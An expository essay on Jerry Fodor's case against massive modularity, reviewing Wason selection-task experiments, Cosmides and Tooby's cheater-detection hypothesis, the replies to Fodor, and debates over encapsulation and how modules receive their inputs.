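# Jerry Fodor's case against massive modularity and the cheater-detection module

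## Mental modules, massive modularity and the four-card test

Massive modularity is the thesis that the human mind, including the parts that reason and judge, consists largely or wholly of specialised mechanisms called modules. Its main defenders are evolutionary psychologists, who explain mental abilities as products of natural selection. Their best-known example is a mechanism for detecting cheaters in social exchanges, meaning people who take a benefit without giving what they owe for it.

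Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) was an American philosopher who made "module" a central term of cognitive science. He rejected both the thesis that the mind consists entirely of modules and the claim that experiments had revealed a module for catching cheaters.

### Fodor's modules

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) asked what parts the mind divides into. The traditional answer lists faculties such as memory, attention and judgment, each of which works on any subject matter. On this view, a lawyer who tells a tort from a misdemeanour uses the same faculty of judgment as a physicist who tells weight from mass. Fodor called such faculties horizontal and contrasted them with vertical faculties, an idea he credited to Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology. A vertical faculty handles one subject matter and does its own remembering and judging within it. Gall was wrong to think that the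 shape of the skull reveals a person's faculties, but Fodor thought he had been treated unfairly and that psychology had lost a good idea along with the bad ones.

Modules are one kind of vertical faculty. Fodor described them by a cluster of typical features rather than a strict definition. A module is domain specific, meaning it accepts only inputs of a certain kind. Its structure is innate, it has its own neural circuitry, and it does not compete with other systems for general resources such as attention. Each feature is a matter of degree, and a system counts as modular if it has them "to some interesting extent". In their later review, *Modularity in Cognition*, Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban count nine features in Fodor's book, including speed, automatic operation and inaccessibility to consciousness.

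Fodor thought informational encapsulation was perhaps the most important feature of a module. An encapsulated module cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. Visual illusions are the usual example, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line ending in fins that splay outward looks longer than a line of the same length ending in arrowheads. It still looks longer to someone who has measured both lines and found them equal, because that knowledge has no effect on the process that estimates length.

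Fodor thought psychologists had confused the claim that perception involves inference with the claim that perception is open to everything the perceiver believes or wants. Encapsulation let him separate the two. In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) accepted the first claim, because what people see goes beyond the pattern of light on the eye, but denied that the second follows from it. Without encapsulation, a mechanism could be quick, automatic and devoted to a single subject, and still draw on everything a person knows. It would then be hard to distinguish the mechanism from the rest of the mind.

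Fodor thought perception and language processing fitted this description. He allowed that the systems controlling action might fit it too, as Samuels (1998) notes in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*. But he thought central cognition (reasoning, judgment and forming beliefs) was a different kind of process. Someone wondering why the car will not start may need to think about the battery, last night's frost or who drove it last, and nothing fixes in advance which facts will matter. Fodor wrote that cognitive science had made almost no progress on thought, perhaps precisely because thought is not modular.

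### The case for massive modularity

Dan Sperber, a French anthropologist and cognitive scientist, called Fodor's title paradoxical in 1994. In a passage that Samuels quotes, Sperber complained that Fodor had put modules only at the mind's periphery and left thought as "a holistic lump lacking joints at which to carve". Sperber proposed that conceptual thought is modular as well. Leda Cosmides, a psychologist, and John Tooby, an anthropologist, had reached a similar view from evolutionary biology. They compared the mind to "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers". Their examples include systems for learning grammar, recognising faces, reading emotions and detecting cheating.

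Samuels pieces together what evolutionary psychologists typically mean by a module: a computational mechanism that is domain specific, innate as a result of natural selection, and shared by all normally developing people. This definition does not include encapsulation. Cosmides and Tooby allowed that some mechanisms may be general, but held that these could have produced adaptive behaviour only when embedded among many specialised ones.

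Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, gave four arguments for massive modularity. The first is an engineering argument. When two problems need different solutions, two specialised devices usually work better than one compromise, which is why bodies have a heart to pump blood and a liver to remove poisons. The same applies to behaviour. Vervet monkeys climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes for an eagle, and stand up and search the grass for a snake. They have a separate alarm call for each predator, because with a single call the listener wouldn't know how to respond.

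A second argument starts from the fact that an organism that learns by trial and error needs some standard for what counts as an error. Cosmides and Tooby argued that no single standard tracks reproductive success across all the things an animal has to do. Avoiding sex with close relatives improves an animal's reproductive success, but generalising the lesson and avoiding helping them too would reduce it. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that there must be at least as many specialised mechanisms as there are domains with incompatible standards of success.

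Experience also teaches too little. People need not die of a snake bite to be wary of snakes, and nobody learns the genetic cost of inbreeding by surveying several generations of cousins. Cosmides and Tooby's most careful example is the rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton derived for helping kin. Selection favours helping a relative only when

C < r × B,

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, both in terms of reproduction, and r is their degree of relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. Suppose that a favour would cost a girl 3 units and bring her brother 4. By Hamilton's rule she should refuse, because 3 is more than half of 4. But selection will have shaped her brother to press for help whenever half her cost is less than his benefit (1.5 against 4), and her mother to press for it whenever the cost is simply less than the benefit (3 against 4). So the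 girl cannot observe the right answer, and the people around her will push her towards the wrong one. Natural selection, working over thousands of generations, can build in a rule that no individual could learn.

The last argument is that a system with no built-in way to tell what is relevant has to search through every alternative it can define, and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of steps. Ten options at each of ten steps give ten billion possible courses of action. Cosmides and Tooby argued that a wholly general system could not solve any biological problem of ordinary complexity in the time available.

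According to the engineering argument, selection is more likely to produce specialised mechanisms than general ones. The other arguments are meant to support a stronger claim, that a mind containing *only* general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive. They are persuasive against that kind of mind, but much less so against the kind Fodor described, with specialised systems at the edges and something more general in the middle. In a related objection, Samuels argues that innate, specialised *knowledge* might perform the functions that Cosmides and Tooby assign to specialised *mechanisms*, with general-purpose processes drawing on it much as a reader uses a library. If so, general arguments from evolution will not settle how the mind is built, and the answer must depend more on experimental evidence.

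### The selection task

Most of that evidence comes from a puzzle that the British psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. According to Cosmides and Tooby in *Can a General Deontic Logic Capture the Facts of Human Moral Reasoning?*, Wason wanted to know whether people spontaneously test a hypothesis by looking for cases that would refute it.

Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is "If a card has a vowel on one side, then it has an even number on the other." Which cards must you turn over to find out whether any card breaks the rule?

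The A must be turned over, because an odd number on its back would break the rule. The K need not be, because the rule doesn't cover consonants. The 4 need not be either, though it is tempting, because a vowel on its back would obey the rule and the rule wouldn't apply to a consonant. The 7 must be turned over, because a vowel on its back would break the rule.

A rule of the form "If P then Q" is broken only when P is true and Q is false, so the correct choice is the P card and the not-Q card. Most people choose P alone, or P and Q. On rules about how things are, only 5% to 30% of people get the answer right, and a semester's course in logic does not help. Wason found that even logicians sometimes got it wrong at first.

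Now change the subject matter. The rule is "If a person is drinking beer, then he must be over 20 years old", and each card stands for one customer in a bar, with the customer's drink on one side and age on the other. It seems obvious that one should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Nobody needs to know what the 25-year-old is drinking, or how old the person with the coke is. These are the same two positions as before:

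| | P | not-P | Q | not-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel rule | A | K | 4 | 7 |
| Drinking-age rule | drinking beer | drinking coke | 25 years old | 16 years old |
| Turn over? | yes | no | no | yes |

Everyday subject matter is not enough to produce this improvement. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, sorted the earlier experiments by the kind of rule they used. All 16 experiments with rules like the drinking-age rule found a substantial effect. Of 19 with other everyday rules, such as rules about food, transport or school, 3 found a substantial effect, 2 a weak one and 14 none.

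### Social contract theory

Cosmides and Tooby's explanation begins with the problem of social exchange in evolutionary biology. Social exchange is cooperation in which each party provides a benefit on condition that the other does something in return. In *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) say it has existed in the human lineage for two million years or more, long enough for natural selection to have produced mechanisms for it. Biologists usually model it as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players gain if both cooperate but each is always tempted to take without giving.

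Suppose that doing a favour loses the giver 1 unit and gains the receiver 3. Over ten rounds, someone who helps unconditionally and meets a partner who never reciprocates loses 10 units, while the partner gains 30. Cheats will therefore spread through a population of unconditional helpers. Someone who stops helping after being cheated loses only 1 unit to the same partner, and two such conditional helpers gain 20 each when they meet. But conditional helping requires some way of telling who has cheated. This is why, according to Cosmides and Tooby (2005) in *Neurocognitive Adaptations Designed for Social Exchange*, reciprocal exchange can evolve and last only in a species that detects cheaters.

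They built on this with social contract theory, the hypothesis that people have an evolved system for reasoning about social contracts, which are rules of the form "If you take the benefit, you must meet the requirement". The system includes a procedure that looks for cheaters. A cheater, in this theory, is someone who intentionally takes the benefit without having met the requirement, so an honest mistake should trigger the procedure only weakly. What counts as cheating depends on whose side one takes, because one party's benefit is the other's requirement.

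If people have a cheater-detection module, they should do well on the selection task when the rule is a social contract, because the cards for the person who took the benefit and the person who did not meet the requirement are then the P and not-Q cards. They should do well even when the contract is completely unfamiliar. They should also look for cheaters even when the logically correct cards are different.

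Cosmides tested the first two predictions with if–then rules from invented cultures. One rule was that if a man eats cassava root, his face must be tattooed. One version of the story presented cassava root as a rationed benefit that men had to earn, which made the rule a social contract. Another version made the same sentence a description: perhaps tattooed men simply lived where cassava grew. The point of the strange content was to rule out the leading explanation at the time, that people succeed when they can remember relevant experiences. Each participant also received a familiar descriptive rule about transport and an abstract rule. There were 24 Harvard undergraduates in each experiment. In the first the contract was a law of the society, and in the second it was a private deal between two people. The percentages choosing exactly P and not-Q were:

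| Rule | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar social contract | 75% | 71% |
| Familiar descriptive rule | 46% | 38% |
| Abstract rule | 25% | 29% |
| Unfamiliar descriptive rule | 21% | 25% |

Two further experiments, with 48 new students, reversed the contract to "If you pay the cost, then you take the benefit". The possible cheaters were now behind the not-P and Q cards, a logically wrong answer that people otherwise almost never give. Yet 67% and 75% of students chose those cards in the two experiments, and only one of the 48 chose P and not-Q. So the contracts had not simply made people more logical.

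These were small groups of students at one university, but the basic contrast has held up well. Cosmides and Tooby report that 65% to 80% of people generally solve social contract problems, with similar patterns in Europe, East Asia and among the Shiwiar, hunter-horticulturalists in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The meaning of the contrast is less clear, because turning a description into a social contract both makes it a rule about exchange and changes it from a statement of fact into a requirement that someone might disobey.

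Fodor disagreed with Cosmides and Tooby on three points. First, he thought the difference between the two kinds of statement explained the results without any mechanism for detecting cheaters. Second, they disagreed about what a module is and what determines which inputs go to which module. Third, they disagreed about whether a mind made of specialised mechanisms could reason as flexibly as people do, especially in abduction, or inference to the best explanation, where any belief may turn out to be relevant.

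## Does logical form explain why people catch cheaters?

In *Why we are so good at catching cheaters*, Fodor (2000) argued that the rules in Cosmides's experiments differed in structure as well as subject matter, and that the structure of a requirement is enough to lead people to choose the right cards. On this view, the cheater-detection effect is "a materials artifact" that results from how the experimenters worded their problems.

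### Fodor's argument

Fodor's example was a version of the drinking-age law: "It is required that if someone is under 18, that person drinks coke." P stands for "is under 18" and Q for "drinks coke," so the two cards to turn over are the 16-year-old (P) and the beer drinker (not-Q).

Without its first four words, the sentence is an indicative conditional, an if–then statement about how things are. It asserts a connection between age and drink but doesn't assert that anybody in particular drinks coke, so people have to work out what would make the whole connection false to see why the beer card matters. With the four words restored, the sentence is a deontic conditional, an if–then rule about what is required or permitted. Fodor thought that such a rule requires what its "then" clause describes, here drinking coke, and that the "if" clause only picks out who has to comply. People therefore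 focus immediately on the coke. Anyone with a beer is plainly not drinking coke, so they only have to check whether that person is under 18. They also turn over the 16-year-old's card, because the requirement applies to 16-year-olds. They get both cards right without thinking about benefits, cheating or exchange.

Fodor defended this reading by contraposition, the rule of logic that makes "If P then Q" equivalent to "If not-Q then not-P". As a plain statement, "If you are under 18, you drink coke" is equivalent to "If you don't drink coke, you are not under 18." But if the law required the whole conditional, Fodor argued, it would also have to require people who don't drink coke not to be under 18. Nobody can obey a requirement to be a certain age, so he concluded that the law must be about drinking coke.

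The argument turns on where the word "required" stands. On a wide reading it covers the whole conditional, and on a narrow reading it covers only Q:

- Wide: required (if P, then Q)
- Narrow: if P, then required (Q)

Contraposing the wide reading gives "required (if not-Q, then not-P)", or anyone who is not drinking coke has to be 18 or over. A 16-year-old can easily comply by not ordering a beer. The absurd rule that a person holding a beer must become 18 follows only if one also moves "required" inside the conditional, which contraposition doesn't license. Cosmides and Tooby make much the same point in *When Falsification Strikes*, their 2008 reply to Fodor, where they say that the law requires people to be over 18 when they drink beer, which anyone can obey. The narrow reading is harmless too. López Astorga (2014) points out in *Deontic Logic, Mental Models, and Wason Selection Task* that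 it contraposes to "If you are not required to drink coke, you are not under 18." Contraposition works on both readings, so it gives no reason to prefer the narrow one.

Fodor could give up this argument and keep his explanation, which needs only that people in fact take the rule narrowly. Cosmides and Tooby have a further objection, drawn from the logician W. V. Quine, who remarked that people often hear an ordinary "if P then Q" as "a conditional affirmation of the consequent", that is, as affirming Q in the case that P. If people hear the vowel rule that way, they should notice the card with the 7 as easily as they notice the beer, but they don't.

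But we can't tell from Quine's remark how the people in these experiments understood their instructions. Fodor could also point to another difference between the problems. In the vowel problem people have to find out whether the rule is true, while in the drinking problem they take the rule as given and look for someone who has broken it. López Astorga credits Yachanin and Tweney with noticing in 1982 that people do well mainly when they are checking for breaches of an established rule. We need experiments to find out how much any of this matters.

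### Adding a requirement to the rule

Beaman, in *Why are we good at detecting cheaters?* (2002), tested Fodor's proposal by adding requirement wording to two rules. The vowel rule now began with the words "It is a requirement of yours that", and a rule about under-18s drinking coke in a pub became a legal requirement. Cosmides and Tooby give the percentages of people who chose the not-Q card:

| | Plain rule | With "requirement" | Gain from wording |
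|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel rule | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| Drinking rule | 65% | 90% | 25 points |
| Gain from content | 40 points | 50 points | |

Fodor was right that the wording matters, but the subject matter has at least twice the effect. Even the plain drinking rule, which is only a description on Fodor's account, scored 25 points higher than the vowel rule with its explicit requirement. Fodor still claimed Beaman's result as support in 2008, because the gap between requirements and descriptions shrinks when the content is the same. Cosmides and Tooby answered that his explanation works only if that gap is large. Beaman also concluded that Fodor's proposal could not account for the cheater-detection effect.

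It is less clear that social exchange explains why people do better with the drinking rule than with the vowel rule. The drinking rule is a familiar law with an obvious purpose, while the vowel rule is an arbitrary puzzle, so the two differ in more than whether someone stands to gain a benefit.

Cosmides and Tooby therefore ran a test with Fodor's own rule. Everyone read that under-18s are required to drink coke, but the not-Q card showed beer for one group and milk for another. In the students' society, beer is a privilege of adults and milk is not, so only the beer card suggests a benefit that someone might take without being entitled to it. On Fodor's account, the cards should be equally easy because neither beer nor milk is coke. Of the 33 people shown the beer card, 75.8% chose it, compared with 53.1% of the 32 people shown the milk card.

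Cosmides and Tooby give no significance test for this difference. A separate calculation from their figures (25 of 33 against 17 of 32) gives a z of about 1.9 and a borderline two-sided p-value of just under 0.06. The drop may also have occurred because a rule against teenagers drinking anything except coke is very odd. A sensible reader may assume that it is meant to keep them off alcohol, in which case the milk drinker has done nothing wrong.

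Another 27 people received the law in its usual form, "If a person is drinking beer, then that person must be over 18." On Fodor's account, this wording should be confusing because it seems to require people to be a certain age. Yet 96.3% chose the not-Q card, which was now the 16-year-old, compared with 75.8% under Fodor's wording, where the not-Q card was the beer. Cosmides and Tooby attribute this to the usual form naming the benefit before the requirement, as a social contract does. It is also the form in which people know the law.

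### Other rules that require something

Fodor wrote as if the whole case for cheater detection depended on comparing requirements with descriptions. The philosopher David Buller adopted Fodor's explanation in 2005. Cosmides and Tooby objected that both had overlooked a large set of experiments in which every rule was deontic. They had run such experiments since the early 1980s, when an explanation like Fodor's still seemed reasonable to them. In 1985 the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed a similar explanation, that people learn a general "permission schema" for any rule of the form "If you are to do A, you must first satisfy R."

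Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, report one of the simplest of these tests. Students at Stanford read about a law made by a tribe's elders, under which anyone doing a certain thing must tie a small piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle. Each student saw a single version, and the researchers counted only those who chose P, not-Q and nothing else:

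| What the law is about | Correct |
|---|---|
| Going out at night | 80% (20 of 25) |
| Staying home at night | 52% (13 of 25) |
| Taking out the garbage | 44% (11 of 25) |
| Taking out the garbage, where this is dangerous and the rock gives protection | 72% (18 of 25) |

The requirement is the same in every row. For a student, going out at night is a benefit, staying home is nothing special, and taking out the garbage is a chore. Cosmides and colleagues attribute the good performance in the last row to a separate evolved system for precautionary rules, which have the form "If you do something dangerous, take this safety measure."

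If deontic form were enough, all four versions should have been easy. But about half the students solved the problem even when there was no benefit and no danger, compared with 21% and 25% for the unfamiliar descriptions in Cosmides's original experiments. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that such rules hint at an exchange or a hazard enough to weakly activate one of the specialised systems. That may be true, but a modest effect of deontic form would explain the same scores. A second experiment makes such an effect less plausible. Students imagined working at the department store Sears and checking whether a manager had signed for any sale over $30 (72% correct), whether a manager had signed any blue inventory form (48%), or whether clerks had filed the blue forms in the right place (32%). All three are store rules, but students did hardly better on the last one than people do on a description.

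In 2008 Fodor responded to the garbage experiment by saying that his grandmother could have predicted the result. He wrote that people care more about "the requirements for doing things that they might want to do". Cosmides and Tooby replied that people do just as well on contracts for corn, potatoes or ostrich eggshells, which no student wants, and that what matters is whether the character in the story wants the thing. A reviewer of the exchange in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepted that the effect is not merely deontic and that the strange examples count against a purely motivational explanation. But the reviewer wanted experimenters to pay people for right answers, and doubted that so few would check the not-Q card on an ordinary rule if $1,000,000 depended on it. This seems a fair request. Fodor's explanation based on motivation also differs from the one he gave in 2000, which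 did not involve what anybody wants.

A stricter test keeps the whole rule the same and changes only the story around it. Cosmides and colleagues described an excellent school, Dover High, which the people of Dover City pay high taxes to support. The rule was that any student sent to Dover High must live in Dover City, and participants had to check whether the volunteers handling the paperwork had broken it. When the volunteers were mothers who might cheat while processing their own children's documents, 68% of 34 participants chose the right pair of cards. When the volunteers were absent-minded elderly ladies who might make innocent mistakes, 27% of 33 did. When the volunteers were angry and wanted to cause chaos, 45% did.

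A larger experiment, with about 350 students, separately varied whether the volunteers meant to break the rule, whether they would benefit from breaking it and whether they could easily break it. When all three factors were present, 64% of the students answered correctly, compared with 46% when two were present and 26% when one or none was.

Logical form can't explain these differences, because the sentence is the same throughout. Cosmides and colleagues argue that a lack of interest in accidents can't explain them either, since people spot accidental breaches of safety rules as readily as deliberate ones. But a cheater detector isn't the only possible explanation. A mother who cheats will put an outsider into the good school, whereas an absent-minded volunteer could just as easily send a Dover City child to the bad one. Someone looking for mistakes might reasonably turn over the cards that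 could reveal that error too, and would be scored as wrong. By contrast, no one checking for breaches of a safety rule would look for a needless gas mask. This explanation fits less well with one part of the larger experiment, in which performance also fell when code numbers hid whose child was whose.

In 2008 Fodor wrote that to show that reasoning is specialised for a subject, Cosmides and Tooby needed to find that logical form makes no difference once content is fixed. Cosmides and Tooby rightly replied that this doesn't follow, because a specialised mechanism can exist in a mind that is also sensitive to form. They added that they had met the demand anyway, with the reversed contracts that led Cosmides's students to choose the logically wrong cards. Reversing a contract changes its logical form but not the exchange. In later work with the Shiwiar, one of the rules was "If you bring me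 a basket of fish, then you can borrow my motorboat." Cosmides and Tooby report that over 80% of the Shiwiar, like Harvard students, chose the cards for the person who took the benefit and the person who didn't meet the requirement, whether the rule was standard or reversed.

Fodor's account does not easily explain these choices. If a deontic rule fixes attention on Q and on whatever contradicts it, people given the motorboat rule should notice the person who did *not* borrow the boat. The same difficulty arises with a rule that the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug used in 1992: an employee who gets a pension must have worked for the firm for over ten years. People in the employer's role check pensioners and employees with short service. People in the employee's role check long-serving employees and those without pensions, though the rule states no obligation for the employer.

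Cosmides and Tooby conclude that the mind contains a special logic of exchange. The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews prefers a simpler explanation. When somebody says that everyone was at the party, we don't infer that Barack Obama was there. We need no special logic of parties for this, because we work out what the speaker meant and then reason normally. Likewise, people who hear an offer of a trade understand more than the words state, including who will owe what to whom. This may well be right, and it would mean that people reason about trades with ordinary logic. But it wouldn't save Fodor's 2000 explanation, since people would be relying on their understanding of trades and not on the structure of a requirement.

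The remaining evidence comes from R.M., a patient with brain damage. Cosmides and Tooby describe a study by Valerie Stone and colleagues (2002) in which healthy people solved 70% of social contract problems and 71% of precaution problems. R.M. solved 70% of the precaution problems but only 39% of the social contract problems. This 31-point gap is more than two and a half standard deviations from the average gap among healthy people, which was close to zero. If people reasoned about all deontic rules in the same way, the damage should have impaired R.M.'s performance on both kinds of problem.

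Fodor responded to the brain evidence by asking, "Who except a dualist would deny it?" His point was presumably that every difference in thought involves some difference in the brain. That is a reasonable answer to a brain scan, but R.M.'s scores show that a person can lose much of the ability to reason about exchanges and keep the ability to reason about precautions. Exactly what R.M. lost is uncertain, because the damage included the anterior temporal cortex, which other researchers connect with understanding people's beliefs and intentions. Cosmides and Tooby themselves say that people need this understanding to interpret an exchange but not a precaution. R.M. may therefore have had trouble understanding beliefs and intentions in general, and the evidence comes from only one patient.

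### Do the cards test reasoning at all?

In *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, Sperber and Girotto (2002) doubt that the selection task can reveal an evolved cheater detector, which is a problem for both sides. Sperber defends massive modularity and doesn't object to the idea of such a detector. But people form intuitions about what is relevant whenever they interpret language, and Sperber and Girotto think that people doing the task pick the cards that seem relevant without reasoning about the rule. The right cards happen to seem relevant for most rules that state a requirement, whereas most rules that describe a fact make the wrong cards seem relevant.

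If this is correct, it should be possible to make the task easy even when the rule only describes something. One can do this by choosing a rule for which the combination of P and not-Q is easy to picture, and telling a story in which finding such a case would matter. In one problem, the prince of an imaginary country, Bagurstan, claims that his free-market policies have left no serious economic problems and says, "if a person is of working age, then this person has a job." A journalist wants to know whether this is true of four citizens. Someone of working age without a job is unemployed, which is a familiar idea and would embarrass the prince. Sperber and Girotto report that 70% of people chose the right cards, compared with 25% when the prince said that people over 65 are without a job.

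In the Bagurstan problem, nobody is trading anything, and the prince's sentence is a description that requires nothing of anyone. Yet people did as well on it as on a typical social contract problem. High scores therefore don't prove that people are detecting cheaters. The result is equally awkward for Fodor, because it shows that a description can be just as easy.

Experimenters can also make the task hard when the rule is a requirement. In an experiment by Girotto and colleagues (2001), the rule was that travellers to East Africa had to be immunised against cholera. When people had to check whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed it, 62% chose P and not-Q. In other versions, people were told that the rule was no longer in force and asked whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway. Only 15% then chose P and not-Q, while 71% chose P and Q, the cards for clients who might have followed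 the rule needlessly.

Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) had already replied to an earlier version of this criticism. They accepted that intuitions of relevance may guide people on ordinary problems, but proposed a "principle of pre-emptive specificity", under which a specialised system tends to take over when it and a general system both respond to the same input. The cheater detector would then handle problems about cheating. Sperber and Girotto hold that intuitions of relevance come first. People have to understand a problem before they can reason about it, and by the time they have understood a problem about cheating, some of the cards already look relevant and people stop there.

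Cosmides and colleagues later used the school experiment against the relevance account. They argued that a breach of the rule should be most relevant when mothers intend to cheat despite the code numbers, because it would show that the safeguards had failed. But only 46% answered correctly in that condition, compared with 64% when there were no code numbers. The argument depends on the researchers' own judgment of what participants would find relevant. The code numbers could equally have made cheating seem unlikely and so hardly worth looking for. Relevance theorists have the same problem, because they can fit their account to almost any result unless they measure relevance independently of the cards people choose.

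## What counts as a module, and how does it get its inputs?

Even if the experiments show that people have a special ability to reason about social exchange, whether this ability belongs to a module depends on what a module is, and Fodor and his opponents also disagreed about that.

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor refused to call every distinct mental mechanism a module. Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (2001) quotes Fodor's complaint that the word would then apply to "anything that would have a proprietary box in a psychologist's information flow diagram". Someone who thinks people reason about everything with one general intelligence can still draw a box for it next to the boxes for memory and vision. If every box counts as a module, massive modularity is true, but Fodor would have no reason to deny it.

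Fodor therefore insisted on encapsulation, which makes the massive modularity thesis much riskier. Suppose you lend a neighbour your ladder in return for a promise to mow your lawn. The lawn stays unmown, and then you hear that the neighbour is in hospital. An encapsulated cheater detector with no access to this news would go on registering a cheat, much as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you learn that they are equal.

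### Modules without encapsulation

Most of Fodor's opponents don't believe reasoning works like this. Cosmides and Tooby expect evolution to connect mechanisms whenever one produces something another can use. They therefore expect encapsulation to be "only an occasional outcome", found where isolation does more good than harm. They think this is unlikely in reasoning, where one set of facts so often bears on another.

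Barrett and Kurzban (2006) proposed defining modules by functional specialisation. On their definition, a module is a mechanism that evolved to do a particular job and accepts inputs of a definable form. They compare modules to skin, the liver and the eyes, which are all specialised although no checklist of features fits all three. Steven Pinker likewise replied to Fodor, in *So How Does the Mind Work* (2005), that he had meant specialisation like that of organ systems, not encapsulated modules. A mechanism can be specialised without being encapsulated. A search engine, for example, does one specialised job but has access to the whole internet. Mechanisms that meet this looser standard can be called functional modules, to distinguish them from the Fodorian kind.

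On this view a mechanism can be closed to some information and open to the rest. Barrett and Kurzban's example is an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues, in which people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like faeces even though they knew it was fudge. Critics objected that people would eat it for a small payment, so their disgust could not be closed to what they knew. Barrett and Kurzban answer that nobody normally has to pay people to eat fudge. The payment gave people a reason to put up with the disgust, but knowing that it was fudge didn't remove the disgust.

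Peter Carruthers, the philosopher who wrote the fullest defence of massive modularity, also weakened the definition of a module. He wrote in 2006 that if the thesis is to be remotely plausible, "by 'module' we cannot mean 'Fodor-module'". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first reduced Fodor's nine features to five and then dropped three more. The remaining two are that damage can impair a module separately from other systems, and that the rest of the mind has no access to its inner workings.

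Carruthers kept a weaker form of encapsulation, which he called wide-scope. A wide-scope module can use any outside information in memory, but it leaves most of it unused on any given occasion. *Massive Modularity* (Villena 2023) explains this in terms of search rules that stop early. For example, someone wondering whether a colleague repays favours might recall only their last three dealings with that colleague.

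By adopting any of these definitions, Fodor's opponents concede his original claim that central cognition does not consist of encapsulated modules. They hold that it consists of mechanisms of another sort. The looser definition also makes modularity less useful for explaining why brain damage can destroy one ability and spare others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. If a mechanism for exchange draws freely on other systems, damage to any of those systems might produce R.M.'s pattern of scores.

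Fodor feared that the looser definition would make massive modularity trivial. Barrett and Kurzban deny this, because a theory of what a mechanism is for predicts which information should affect it. Social contract theory, for instance, predicts that people will check different cards in the pension problem when they switch from the employer's role to the employee's. This is a good defence of particular hypotheses, which can turn out to be false, but a poor defence of the general thesis. Villena objects that probably every cognitive mechanism is specialised to some extent, so every mechanism would be a module. Barrett and Kurzban come close to accepting this when they write that it isn't useful to ask whether a system "is or is not" modular.

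### A device for modus ponens

Fodor and Sperber tested their definitions on an imaginary device that applies only one rule of logic, modus ponens, which concludes "Q" from "P" and "If P then Q". Suppose you believe that Anna's car is in the drive, and that if her car is in the drive, she is at home. The device adds the belief that she is at home, even if you have just seen her at the supermarket. A more sensible system would use that information to question one of the two premises, but the device has no way to do this.

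Sperber considers a mechanism that performs modus ponens a perfect example of a module, a kind of cognitive reflex. Fodor denied that it was encapsulated at all, because modus ponens applies to beliefs about anything. He would have accepted a restricted version that worked only on beliefs about numbers.

Sperber replied by separating a device's inputs from its database. The inputs are the representations it processes, and the database is the information it can look up while processing them. A device for recognising words takes in speech sounds and looks them up in a mental dictionary. Encapsulation is a limit on the database. Neither the general modus ponens device nor the version for numbers looks anything up, so they are equally encapsulated. They differ only in the inputs they accept, which is a difference in domain specificity.

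Sperber seems to be right by Fodor's own account of encapsulation. Barrett and Kurzban go further and argue that even the general device is domain specific, because it accepts only if–then statements and whatever goes with them. Cosmides and Tooby instead count modus ponens among the relatively general procedures they think people have alongside specialised ones. Their usage is clearer, because if a rule that applies to every subject is domain specific, the term no longer separates a mind with general logic from a mind without it.

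One explanation of the cheater-detection results on the selection task is that people understand what an offer of a trade implies and then reason about it with ordinary logic. That logic would be modular by Barrett and Kurzban's standard. So even if everyone agreed that a module does the reasoning, Cosmides and Tooby would still have to show that it is specialised for exchange.

Sperber's distinction is also harder to apply to reasoning than to word recognition. In the school experiment, people chose different cards when they knew that the volunteers were mothers with something to gain. This knowledge could have been an input to the cheater detector or outside information that the detector looked up. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that if everything a mechanism uses counts as an input, then every mechanism is encapsulated. Barrett and Kurzban accept that inputs can't be distinguished from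 outside influences unless one pictures a module as a pipe with a single entrance and sealed walls.

### The input problem

Fodor also argued that a mind made entirely of modules could not get the right information to each of them. If one module deals only with triangles and another only with squares, something has to determine which module receives each shape. If one mechanism sorts the shapes, it has to accept both triangles and squares, so it is less specialised than either module. If each module has its own sorter, something still has to get the right representations to each sorter, so the same problem arises again. Wilson (2004), in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, quotes Fodor's conclusion that "mechanisms that operate as modules presuppose mechanisms that don't".

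The regress could end at the senses, but only if each module responds to something the senses can pick up. Light affects the eye and sound affects the ear without anything sorting them first, and a visual system can detect a triangle's corners. Collins (2001), in *Fodor Encapsulated*, notes Fodor's point that not even language has a perceptible mark of this kind, since people can speak or sign it. Cheating is even harder to detect this way, because a man with no tattoo who eats cassava root looks the same whether he is breaking a law or merely comes from a place where cassava grows. Collins adds that if cheating had a perceptible mark, it would be almost impossible to get away with.

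Wilson thinks the argument proves less than Fodor wanted, because it shows only that some parts of the mind must be less specialised than others, and they could all still be modular to some degree. If whatever feeds a module must be less modular than the module itself, then the perceptual systems that feed everything else should be the least modular of all, which is odd because they were Fodor's best examples of modules. According to Wilson, Fodor considered only what goes into a mechanism and ignored the variety of what can come out. For example, a mechanism that accepts only outlines and counts their corners could supply separate modules for triangles, squares and pentagons, and it would be broader than any of them without being anything like a general intelligence.

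*Modularity in Cognition* summarises a different reply, which Barrett made in 2005. Fodor assumed that information reaches a module through a fixed channel, so something must choose the channel. Barrett compared modules to enzymes, which need no such channel. Many kinds of enzyme float among the same molecules in a cell, and each has a binding site that fits only certain molecules. Lactase, for example, splits the sugar in milk but not table sugar, although nothing has sorted the sugars beforehand. Mental modules might likewise all have access to a common pool of representations, with each module reacting only to those of the right form.

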